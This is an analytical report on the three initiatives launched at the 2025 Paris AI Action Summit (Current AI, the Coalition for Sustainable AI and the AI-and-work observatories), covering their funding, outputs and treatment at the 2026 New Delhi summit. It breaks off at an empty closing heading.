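# What the 2025 Paris AI summit launched: Current AI, the Coalition for Sustainable AI and the AI and work observatories

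## What the Paris summit launched and how New Delhi took it up

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series of government summits on AI, after Britain's at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's in Seoul in May 2024. Around sixty governments and international bodies signed a joint statement. France and its partners also launched three bodies meant to outlast the summit: Current AI, a foundation with $400 million in initial commitments; the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a voluntary group concerned with AI and the environment; and a network of observatories that study AI's effects on work. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland will host another in Geneva in June 2027.

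### Why Paris moved away from safety

The first two summits dealt mostly with the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. At Bletchley Park, governments warned of "catastrophic" harm and of losing control over systems that do not follow human intent, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* recalls. In Seoul, AI companies promised to define thresholds of unacceptable risk and to test their models' capabilities. Both meetings were also small. Britain capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. More than 1,000 people attended the Paris summit.

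President Emmanuel Macron wanted a different agenda as well as more participants. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives three official reasons: a few private companies held too much of the AI market, emerging and developing countries had asked for access to AI services and help in building skills, and AI's energy use was on an "untenable trajectory". It cites forecasts that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. These concerns explain the interest in public-interest AI, meaning data, models and tools built for general benefit and open to wide use. The rest of the programme covered work, culture, trust and international governance.

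France also had a plainer motive, money. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors on the summit's first day that they had confirmed €109 billion of private investment for France, much of it for data centres. He promised simpler rules and faster permits. It is a little odd to call AI's energy use unsustainable and court data centres in the same week. Macron's answer was that France had low-carbon nuclear electricity to spare, so companies could simply "plug, baby, plug". That addresses the carbon from running data centres in France, but not data centres elsewhere or the water and hardware that any data centre consumes.

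### What the governments signed

The AI Action Summit's joint *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs and covers only civil uses of AI. It is a non-binding political declaration with no budget, deadlines or penalties for governments that ignore it.

The summit statement describes the initiatives briefly and in uneven detail. On public-interest AI, the signatories reported that founding members "have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". A footnote lists nine of them: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. On the environment, the signatories wrote of "promoting an international discussion on AI and environment" and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, but they did not name the Coalition for Sustainable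 AI. On work, they recognised a need for better shared knowledge through "the creation of network of Observatories", but did not say who would create or fund it.

*L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a French Foreign Ministry memo from May, describes the first two initiatives more fully. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, and the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, run the third.

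| Initiative | Founders | Type of body | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | France and other governments, with philanthropies and companies | Foundation based in Paris | Make AI accessible to all by funding projects in the public interest |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union | Voluntary coalition of countries, companies and other organisations | Shrink AI's environmental footprint and use AI for environmental ends |
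| Network of Observatories | Paris summit participants, with the ILO and the OECD | Network of bodies that study AI and work | Anticipate what AI will mean for workplaces, training and education |

The number of signatories varies by source. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 countries and blocs, and the French Foreign Ministry gives 64 countries and international organisations. A longer version of the list has 73 entries, including universities, associations and the AI company Hugging Face. Removing a duplicate entry for Estonia and the eight entries that are not governments or intergovernmental bodies leaves 64, which is probably where the French figure comes from.

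China signed the text, but the United States and Britain did not, and their absence dominated the news. According to Reuters, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would sign only what served its national interest. A British government spokesperson also told the *Financial Times*, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address hard questions of national security. Washington, by contrast, reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

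### What survived the trip to New Delhi

In the last paragraph of their statement, the Paris signatories listed four events in 2025 at which they would "follow up on our commitments", including an AI summit in Kigali and the AI for Good summit. The next summit in their own series was not on the list, although India had announced in Paris that it wanted to host it. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, because of the lack of tangible results, and a return to existing forums such as the UN's.

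India held its summit, and the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has more signatories than the Paris one. Ninety countries endorsed it, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The signatories include the United States and Britain, as well as China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian copy of the Paris list, 51 signed again. The seven missing are Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Nigeria's absence is notable because it was a founding backer of Current AI.

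The New Delhi text mentions none of the three Paris initiatives. The closest it comes is a phrase in the preamble about working "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". The participants instead took note of, or recognised, nine frameworks, platforms and handbooks from their own summit, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of AI uses that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions. The document is short, but it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

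The subjects fared better than the bodies. All three Paris themes are still there, each in a narrower form:

- Public-interest AI became "democratizing AI resources", with an emphasis on affordable access. The Paris priority of avoiding market concentration is gone.
- The environment became energy efficiency, for which the declaration points to voluntary principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure. The participants acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but the words "sustainable", "climate" and "environment" do not occur.
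- Work became skills. The participants noted principles for reskilling and a playbook on training workers, where the Paris signatories had also written of working conditions and of dialogue between employers and workers.

"Inclusive" and "diversity" are also missing. They were among the words that reportedly put off Washington in 2025, so their absence may help explain why the list of signatories grew.

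The French continued their initiatives alongside the declaration. In a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron said that France and India had launched Current AI together and that the Coalition had more than 200 supporters. The next day Anne Bouverot, his special envoy for AI and the organiser of the Paris summit, announced a translation tool from Current AI and an Indian partner, and a competition for energy-efficient AI with India and others, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026). She also said that France and India now co-chaired a working group on resilience. Neither transcript mentions the observatories on work.

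Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration provides for reporting on earlier promises. They don't require anyone to publish figures, assign a body to collect them, or set any deadlines. The New Delhi participants said only that they looked forward to "continued cooperation" in turning their aspirations into action. In New Delhi, only two speakers, both French, reported on the Paris initiatives, and they had every reason to present them well.

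### Geneva, June 2027

The Swiss summit may or may not change this. It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of its direction. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and gives the summit's aim as partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". Bouverot had similarly promised "longer-term initiatives" before Paris. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

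The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop that Swiss officials co-hosted in May 2026 with more than 65 participants. The officials said they wanted continuity for the outcomes of the summit series. Participants asked for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each, as well as reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The Asian group asked whether anyone would track promises from earlier summits and carry them forward to Geneva. The two Swiss announcements of August 2026 contain no such register, though there is still time to add one at very little cost.

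### Verdicts on Paris

Much of the criticism of the Paris summit came from people who thought it had dropped the one subject that mattered. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" on the company's website. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, wrote that, given the science, leaders should take major risks far more seriously, as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* goes further, saying that Paris ignored the earlier promises "entirely". That is slightly too strong, since the signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But they added nothing to those commitments, which is nearly as bad for a meeting that was supposed to build on them.

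Laura Caroli, writing for CSIS, found the concrete actions "comparatively few" for a summit about action. She listed the public-interest platform, more engagement on the environment "without substantial commitments", and the observatories.

France defends the wider agenda as deliberate. Its Foreign Ministry wrote that France had sought to look beyond risks, and it counted about sixty deliverables and a statement that brought developed and emerging countries together. The statement did have more signatories than its predecessors, which had 29 at Bletchley Park and 11 in Seoul. The sixty deliverables are less convincing, because launching a body counts as one whether or not the body goes on to do anything.

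People interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* were divided, and some had mixed views themselves. Several saw a contradiction between politicians' talk of public benefit and their push to cut regulation. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, liked the emphasis on public-interest AI but warned that such a loose term could turn into "public interest washing". Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, was the most positive. He said he had attended many government events that produced handshakes and warm words, but the ones that matter result in "institutions, money, change and delivery". He thought Current AI was such a result, though he was speaking within weeks of its launch, when it had been set up and promised money but little else had happened.

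### Four questions for each initiative

Bracken's test is a good one and can be applied to all three initiatives by asking whether each was set up and funded, what it produced, and what changed as a result.

The first question, whether an initiative exists, is the easiest to answer. It exists if it has people who run it, members or staff, and some rules, and a mention in a summit statement doesn't provide any of these.

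Funding figures need more care because summits nearly always announce commitments (money promised), which can differ greatly from disbursements (money paid out). Desmarais reported in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* that the €109 billion for France included an existing deal with the United Arab Emirates worth between €30 billion and €50 billion. A year later Macron told the New Delhi audience that France was delivering the investment, with "58 billion in 2025". He did not say whether companies had spent that sum, signed contracts for it or announced it again.

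The last two questions separate outputs from effects. An output is something an initiative produces, such as a grant, a report or a piece of software. An effect is a change the initiative causes. For example, if an observatory publishes a study of AI in call centres and a government rewrites its training programme because of it, the study is an output and the new programme is an effect. It is difficult to show that an initiative caused a change, because the change might have happened anyway. A company that joined the Coalition, for instance, may already have been shrinking its models to save money.

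## Current AI: the foundation for public-interest AI

Current AI is a nonprofit that gives grants for public-interest AI and builds AI products with partners. Of the three Paris initiatives, only Current AI launched with a large sum of money, an initial $400 million. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reported that its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The launch release, the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), sets out three areas of work, which are data, openness and accountability. Current AI would widen access to valuable local datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education, promote open standards and tools, and support transparency, audits of AI systems and public debate about them.

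### Who promised the money

The release names seven "core partners": the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. It also lists five "supporters", including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. Eleven technology executives and investors also lent their names. The release does not include individual pledge amounts.

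Reporters have given a figure only for France's share. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* puts it at €100 million. *Current AI quiere ser la web pública de la IA* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, a Spanish site for web professionals, counts 100 million from France within a total in dollars. Either way, France promised roughly a quarter of the total, since €100 million was worth about $103 million in February 2025. Neither the launch release nor The Next Web's article gives the amount France has actually paid.

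Kahn called the $400 million an "initial endowment", which is probably too generous. An endowment is normally money that a foundation invests to fund its work from the returns. At a typical return of 5%, $400 million would yield $20 million a year. In July 2026, The Next Web still described the money as commitments.

The number of governments is also confusing. The release says that eight governments "committed to supporting the partnership", but it lists nine country partners. Kahn's count of eight countries in addition to France explains the difference. The joint statement from the Paris summit also lists nine, but it has India where the release has Switzerland, so ten governments appear on at least one list. India is missing from the release even though Macron told the New Delhi audience that France and India had launched Current AI together. It's also unclear whether the other governments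 promised any money. The release credits the $400 million partly to "other leading governments", but France is the only government among the core partners.

The total has hardly moved since the launch. In July 2026, seventeen months later, The Next Web wrote that commitments "now top $400m". To reach $2.5 billion by early 2030, Current AI would have to bring in nearly $50 million a month from then on. The wording of the target has also become looser. Kahn wrote that the foundation wanted to "raise" the sum, while The Next Web wrote that it aims to "mobilise" it, a term fundraisers often use to include money that other organisations spend alongside their own.

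### Data before computing power

Martin Tisné founded Current AI while he was chief executive of the AI Collaborative and France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit, so he had ties to two of the core partners. He told Kahn that a lack of data, not of computing power, holds back public goods in AI.

Tisné reasoned that the data needed for a model that helps to cure cancer, or to analyse government policy, is mostly not on the internet, so developers cannot simply collect it. Governments hold some of it but do not make it easy to access. They could also create valuable datasets that companies cannot, as long as they protect people's privacy. Tisné wanted to combine such data with small models built for particular tasks, which need less energy and are easier to check for bias. He thought the market "could go either way", towards a few firms with closed models or towards open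 models that anybody can use.

This strategy is sensible for a foundation of Current AI's size, and also convenient, because $400 million buys relatively few AI chips. The argument is strongest for specialised models, where one good dataset can determine how well the model works. It is weaker for a general chatbot, which needs computing power both for training and for answering each question. Macron seems to have intended something broader from the start, since his statement in the release promised partners "data, infrastructures and computing power".

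Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, spoke at the launch of its first device at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. She had previously run AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and before that founded littleBits, which made educational electronics kits. According to Granted AI, a company that lists funding opportunities, one strand of Current AI's work, "Build", develops public-interest AI, from hardware to applications. Another, "Bridge", provides shared resources for groups working on such projects around the world.

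### An offline device for 22 languages

Suno Sutra is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI made it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology division, and it is probably the translation tool that Anne Bouverot announced in New Delhi. Users talk to it, so they do not need to know how to read or type. Because the AI models run on the device rather than in a distant data centre, it can work in a village without a signal, and what people say to it can stay on the device. However, a device this small can only run fairly small models.

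Digital India's *Breaking Barriers*, a government note on a session at the summit, says the aim is to give every citizen access to AI, whatever their connectivity, literacy or language. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* describes a live demonstration in which the device ran entirely offline. The demonstration is good evidence that the device works, but gives little indication of how well it works in each of the 22 languages. Quality probably varies, because there is far more recorded speech and text to learn from in Hindi than in languages such as Bodo or Santali.

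Current AI does not seem to plan to sell Suno Sutra itself. The Tribune's *digital india bhashini division current ai and kalpa impact launch vyoma innovation* calls it a "reference device", an open design that others can copy and adapt. The two partners and Kalpa Impact, which organised the launch session, have since started the VYOMA Innovation Challenge to get developers to build on it. The Next Web's example of a user is an Indian farmer who photographs a dying plant and wants to look it up, but speaks no English. Suno Sutra will help her only when somebody manufactures a version she can afford.

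### A map of open-source AI

In early July 2026, Current AI published the Open Source AI Gap Map, which aims to identify missing parts of open-source AI. The map's description, reproduced by The Living Library, calls the field "seriously robust, but fragmented, duplicative, and hard to see as a coherent whole". Thousands of developers work on separate pieces, and five teams can easily build the same tool while nobody builds the one that all five need. According to the announcement on beSpacific, a research blog, the map should eventually show which layers get too much or too little investment.

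*Open Source AI Gap Map*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports that the map's first version covers 421 products from 228 organisations in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Current AI sorted them into 14 categories across three layers (model components, infrastructure, and the products that users see). About 24,400 further items are in an uncategorised "long tail" and get no score until somebody has researched them.

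The detailed part of the map covers less than 2% of the projects surveyed. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a few hundred well-known tools probably account for most of the use, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the map so far. For example, only 12% of the detailed entries are datasets. This would fit Tisné's view that data is the scarce ingredient, but it could just as well mean that the researchers started with software, which is easier to find.

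The map could help Current AI find the gaps it wants to fill. Outsiders can also use it to check whether the foundation's later grants address those gaps.

### Alpha Chat

The most ambitious project is an open-source AI stack, in which every layer needed to run an AI product (hardware, data, models, software and interface) is free to inspect and reuse. Current AI has given itself twelve months to assemble an easy-to-use product from such parts. It calls the project AI Potluck, after a dinner where every guest brings a dish. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* promises that every component will be open source.

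Current AI's first milestone was Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot it launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, put it together in seven weeks. The Next Web reports that each contributed a piece, such as a model, safety tools or computing power.

The model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Many supposedly open models are only "open-weight", meaning the developer releases the finished model but not the data or methods behind it. The Apertus team released those too, so outsiders can check what went into the model and, with enough computing power, rebuild it. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of provenance, openness, governance and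 multilingual ability. These criteria don't include general ability at hard tasks, which is what most people want from a chatbot.

Alpha Chat's interface differs from those of commercial chatbots in several ways. It does not present itself as a person or try to keep users talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click. Another view shows each tool as the system uses it. These are good features, and some would be hard for a company to copy if its income depends on how long people stay.

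Seven weeks is fast, but the speed owes more to the supply of existing parts than to Current AI. The Swiss had already done the expensive work of training the model, with the support of a national supercomputing centre. Bdeir made much the same point when she said that the open-source ecosystem is "full of incredible building blocks". Current AI has so far avoided the cost of computing power mainly because others paid it.

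AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* has since announced a second version, Alpha v0.2, with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI, one of its original supporters, to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that large models serve poorly. The agreement has not yet produced any output.

### The first grants

Current AI awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants fund datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their Amazon territory, and tools for auditing AI systems, according to The Next Web. These projects, which cover both data and accountability, are closer to the original plan than the chatbot is.

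They also reflect Bdeir's main complaint about large AI companies, that they add languages to their models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". For some Indigenous languages, she said, missionaries' translations of the Bible become training data before the communities have agreed. Current AI responds by building with the communities and keeping the data local, though Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data. Alpha Chat has a milder form of the same problem, because Apertus was trained largely on text crawled from the web. Its developers left out sites that had opted out of AI crawling, but the owners of the remaining sites had not necessarily consented.

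The $3.2 million awarded in the first round is only 0.8% of the $400 million. Current AI's total spending also includes the device, the map, the chatbot and the staff. The grantees may not have received the full $3.2 million yet, since funders often pay in instalments.

Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten American foundations, is a useful comparison to Current AI. Its members include Ford and MacArthur, which also back Current AI. It launched in October 2025 (Griffin, 2026, *Humanity AI's First $18M*), and its first round of grants totaled more than $18 million (Mellon Foundation, 2026, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*).

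| | Current AI | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | February 2025 | October 2025 |
| Money promised | $400 million | $500 million over five years |
| First grants | $3.2 million, June 2026 | $8 million, May 2026 |
| Time from launch to first grants | 16 months | 7 months |
| First grants as a share of money promised | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Humanity AI also set aside $10 million for an open call planned for that summer, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. On these figures, it committed twice the share in less than half the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Current AI, which had to hire a chief executive and was also developing products. A group of established foundations can start with organisations it already knows, and Griffin saw no sign of a competition for most of the first awards. But Current AI is no more open. According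 to Granted AI, its website listed no open calls for 2026, grant sizes, eligibility rules or deadlines, which is odd for an organisation with accountability among its founding aims.

### Is it big enough to matter?

Current AI's funding looks tiny beside the industry's spending. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year. At that rate, Alphabet would spend the $400 million committed to Current AI in about 17 hours, though not all of its capital spending is for AI. The commitments come to about five cents for each person in the world. Bdeir describes the goal as a "public option", an alternative to private AI that is "available to anyone, for free", like the World Wide Web.

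The comparison with the Web has another weakness. The Web spread because its standards were free, so anyone could put up a page on their own computer at their own expense. With a chatbot, somebody has to pay for every answer. TIC's en la Web makes roughly this objection in an article whose title says that $400 million won't pay your bill for tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. The article calls Current AI a necessary bet but, drawing on work with clients who want something like ChatGPT for less money, doubts that a manifesto will help when one of them asks for a chatbot on their website. An open model saves the licence fee, but the client still needs a computer to run it on. The Next Web questions whether a nonprofit can out-build companies that give their models away to gain market share.

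The corporate funders pose a different kind of problem, because Google and Salesforce both sell AI and Current AI is supposed to support audits of AI systems, presumably including theirs. Bdeir responds that the backers are "not investors, they're funders" and expect no return. That addresses the profit motive but not the funders' influence, because a foundation that still has to raise about $2 billion has good reason not to annoy its existing donors. Gaia Marcus's worry about "public interest washing" applies here, and Current AI could do much to address it by publishing how much each funder has pledged and paid, and what say each has in its decisions.

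Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She has a point about the grants. A language with 50,000 speakers may have no usable dataset, and a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for the first one, which no company would make. Her reply is much less convincing as a defence of Alpha Chat or of the public option as a whole, because a free alternative for everyone requires scale by definition, and the $2.5 billion target is also a matter of scale.

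## The Coalition for Sustainable AI

The Coalition for Sustainable AI is an informal network that France leads with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. Unlike Current AI, it has no money to give away. In a spring 2026 presentation, the coalition described itself as "not a legal entity", with "no financial commitment" from anyone who joins.

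French officials call the Coalition's two aims "green AI" and "AI for green". Green AI means reducing the electricity and water that data centres consume, the mining needed for their hardware and the waste they produce. AI for green means using AI to help the environment, such as by running power grids more efficiently or spotting illegal deforestation. The two aims can conflict, because a company can pursue AI for green by selling more AI, which makes green AI harder to achieve.

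### What members agree to

According to the founding document of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, companies, associations and research institutions join as "members", and governments and international organisations join as "supporters". Both groups endorse a "shared vision" about a page long. Applicants fill in an online form or email the French environment ministry, and the Coalition then adds their logos to its website.

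In it, participants "understand the need to focus on" standard methods for measuring AI's impact, assessments that run from mining to waste, reporting by companies, and research into more efficient algorithms. They also want AI infrastructure to fit global environmental commitments. They agree that mechanisms "should be established" for companies to disclose the impact of their AI products, but a company can endorse this without disclosing anything itself. Participants do not have to endorse each other's projects, which the Coalition lists in an online hub with a disclaimer.

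### Who joined, and who did not

Official counts of the coalition's partners and countries differ slightly. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) gives 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. UNEP's version of the release, published under the same title (2025), gives more than 100 partners and eleven countries. Partners that joined late probably explain the gap. The environment minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, welcomes "more than 80 members" in the ministry's version and "more than 90" in UNEP's.

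DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, listed thirteen governments, adding Cyprus, India and Italy to the French ministry's ten. India's status is unclear, as it was with Current AI. It is missing from the ministry's founding list, but a year later in New Delhi, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, called it a founding member.

The founding companies include the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, IBM, the French AI developer Mistral AI, China's Baidu and less obvious names such as L'Oréal. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are not on the list. DatacenterDynamics noted at the time that none of the largest cloud providers had joined, and neither had Anthropic. Their absence is a serious gap because those companies build many of the world's biggest data centres and decide how to power them.

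The Coalition has more than doubled in size since then. Le Hénanff reported that it had over 220 partners and the backing of 15 countries and eight international organisations, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026). The only newcomer she named was the Netherlands. Google supplied a model for a competition that the Coalition supported in 2026, but this does not by itself make Google a member.

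Britain supported the Coalition from the start but refused to sign the Paris summit statement, although neither is binding. It said it objected to the statement over global governance and national security, which the Coalition does not deal with. A narrow forum can evidently attract governments that would not agree on a broader text.

### The launch deliverables

The French ministry's release also described work by the Coalition's partners. Four of the promised items are easy to check.

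| Deliverable | Who produced it | Due | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory on energy and AI | International Energy Agency (IEA) | 10 April 2025 | June 2025 |
| Roadmap for environmental standards | More than 30 public and private partners | At the summit | February 2025, with a second version in February 2026 |
| Report on measuring AI's footprint | ITU working group | Before the COP30 climate conference in November 2025 | Not in the Coalition's spring 2026 presentation |
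| Guide to buying efficient data centres | UNEP | March 2025 | 12 June 2025 |

The IEA's observatory is probably the most useful of the four. It has interactive tools for exploring data centres' electricity use by region and 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector. The IEA announced during the summit that its director, Fatih Birol, had promised the observatory for the same day as a special report on energy and AI. The report came out in April and the observatory two months later. According to its own timeline, the IEA had gathered more than 500 people before the summit to plan its work on the subject. It also develops and maintains the observatory itself, so it would very likely have built something similar without the Coalition.

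The standards roadmap addresses inconsistent measurement of AI's environmental impact. Two companies can publish very different figures for the same model if one counts only the electricity its chips use and the other adds cooling, training and hardware manufacturing. The roadmap contains guidelines for assessing the impact and identifies where three standards bodies could work together: the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE. Pannier-Runacher presented it as a concrete result achieved "within the framework of the coalition", but she was launching the Coalition that day, so the partners must have done the work beforehand. The roadmap is only a plan for standards, and the Coalition's presentation still describes the work as ongoing.

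The ITU's working group was supposed to test different AI workloads, measure their footprint and recommend improvements. The Coalition's presentation, from several months after COP30, includes the group's aims and a contact address but no final report. The ITU may have published one elsewhere, but publicising such work is most of what the Coalition does, so the omission is some reason to doubt it.

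UNEP's 77-page *Sustainable procurement guidelines for data centres and servers* (2025) gives buyers criteria that they can write into a contract, according to its catalogue entry. One is power usage effectiveness, which is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers. A score of 2 means that cooling and other overheads use as much electricity as the computers do. Other criteria cover water, cooling and the efficiency of the equipment.

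UNEP's guidelines offer practical help to governments without their own data-centre engineers, but an efficient building can still run a wasteful model. UNEP started work on them well before the Paris summit. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, discussed a draft in *UN body's data center guidelines cause concern* (2024), and in January 2025 it concluded that the text needed more work.

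At least three of the four appeared, two of them a few months late, which is a respectable record for a summit. Most of the credit belongs to organisations that were already doing the work. The Coalition gave them publicity and, for the roadmap, a deadline.

### The Coalition's own work

The Coalition's own work is mainly introducing people to each other. It runs a directory of members, sends out briefings on opportunities and took part in nine large events in 2025, from the UN Ocean Conference to COP30. Its hub lists 25 projects on making AI greener and 41 on using AI for the environment. It has also advertised a networking breakfast in Paris, and there have been others since.

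The Coalition's work has led to some more specific projects. France and Mercator Ocean International, an ocean-data organisation, steer a group of more than 30 members working on AI for oceans and coasts. The French environment ministry and its partners ran a start-up competition in the same field in 2026. The Coalition also planned a guide to help governments buy sustainable AI systems, due in the second half of that year. In autumn 2026, the news on the Coalition's home page featured a project-pitching session for researchers and a breakfast with Mistral AI, but not the guide.

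The Coalition's most plausible effect is a UN resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. The UN Environment Assembly, in which governments set the UN's environmental agenda, adopted it in December 2025. The Coalition describes it as the first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment. Kenya, a founding supporter of the Coalition, proposed the resolution, which suggests that the Coalition may have played a part. But Kenya had its own reasons to care about the subject, and its membership alone does not show that the Coalition brought about the resolution.

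At the New Delhi summit, a working group led by India's power ministry and France's environment ministry produced voluntary guiding principles on "resilient, innovative and efficient" AI, which the Coalition counts among its own initiatives. In the passage the Coalition quotes in its presentation, countries are "encouraged to consider" suitable policies, including the use of public procurement to spread efficient hardware and models. Procurement is a good tool because governments buy a lot of computing and can set conditions without passing a law, but encouragement to consider it is a very weak request. The New Delhi declaration also refers to a playbook on AI infrastructure, which the Coalition does not list among its initiatives.

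### The Resilient AI Challenge

The working group's more substantial product was a competition in model compression, making a trained model smaller so that it uses less energy and memory. France, India and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, launched it at the summit on 20 February 2026. An earlier competition, the Frugal AI Challenge, had drawn more than 60 teams before the Paris summit to build low-energy models for tasks such as detecting climate misinformation and illegal deforestation.

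The new contest had three categories, each with one existing model to compress, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Resilient AI Challenge*. Teams worked on Mistral AI's Voxtral Realtime for turning speech into text, Google's Gemma 4 for describing images in text, or Sarvam-30b, from the Indian company Sarvam, for text alone. They could, for example, store the model's numbers with fewer digits (quantisation) or use fewer of the specialised parts that some models switch on for each word. Entrants had to publish their compressed models for others to use.

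The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *FAQ SHEET* describes two scoring steps. A compressed model first had to meet an 80% quality threshold on tests that the organisers kept secret. The organisers then ranked the models that passed by the total energy each used to complete all the tests on identical hardware. They did not adjust for answer length, so the extra energy used to generate longer answers counted against a model.

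This design is sensible because it rewards saving energy rather than just reducing file size. The 80% threshold is fairly generous, however. The Coalition announced that the winners had made models much more efficient "without compromising performance", but if the threshold means 80% of the original model's quality, as one entrant assumed, a team could have won with a noticeably worse model.

The winners, announced in Geneva on 8 July, came from three countries:

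- Speech: a team from India's Military College of Telecommunication Engineering.
- Images: LiteMind, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software and Beijing Forestry University.
- Text: a team from Wavestone, a French consultancy.

The Coalition's announcement does not include the energy each winner saved. Wavestone (2026) reported that its team had cut "resource consumption" by 45% while maintaining performance, but did not specify whether the resource was electricity. The organisers had not set an energy baseline before the contest's first round, so there was no official figure to check such a claim against. Under the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *TERMS RESILIENT AI CHALLENGE*, the results are not a "production-ready" evaluation, and winners may not use them to vouch for a model's accuracy.

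One speech entry was much better documented. In *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime, FP8 dynamic (Round 2)*, Hugging Face user ltl1605 compared two ways of storing the model's numbers more compactly. On the entrant's own computer, the original model used 570.9 watt-hours to complete a set of tests in 13 languages. The version submitted to the contest used 515.0, a saving of 9.8%. The other version used 38% less memory than the original but saved only 3.9% of the energy, because it ran much more slowly.

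One person took these measurements, using different hardware from the official tests and a different model from the one behind Wavestone's 45%, so they do not contradict that figure. They do show that a smaller model does not automatically save much energy. The entry's page listed 53 downloads in the previous month, too few to affect the world's electricity use, although a winning technique could spread if a large company adopted it.

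The Coalition's role in the competition is also debatable. The Coalition presents the competition as one of the initiatives it leads, but the rules name France, India and UNESCO as organisers and the Coalition as a supporter, alongside Mistral AI and others. A French government office specialising in digital platforms carried out the evaluation. The French government also helps to run the Coalition, so the distinction may matter little in practice, but it makes it harder to tell what would not have happened without the Coalition.

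### Window-dressing or a useful forum?

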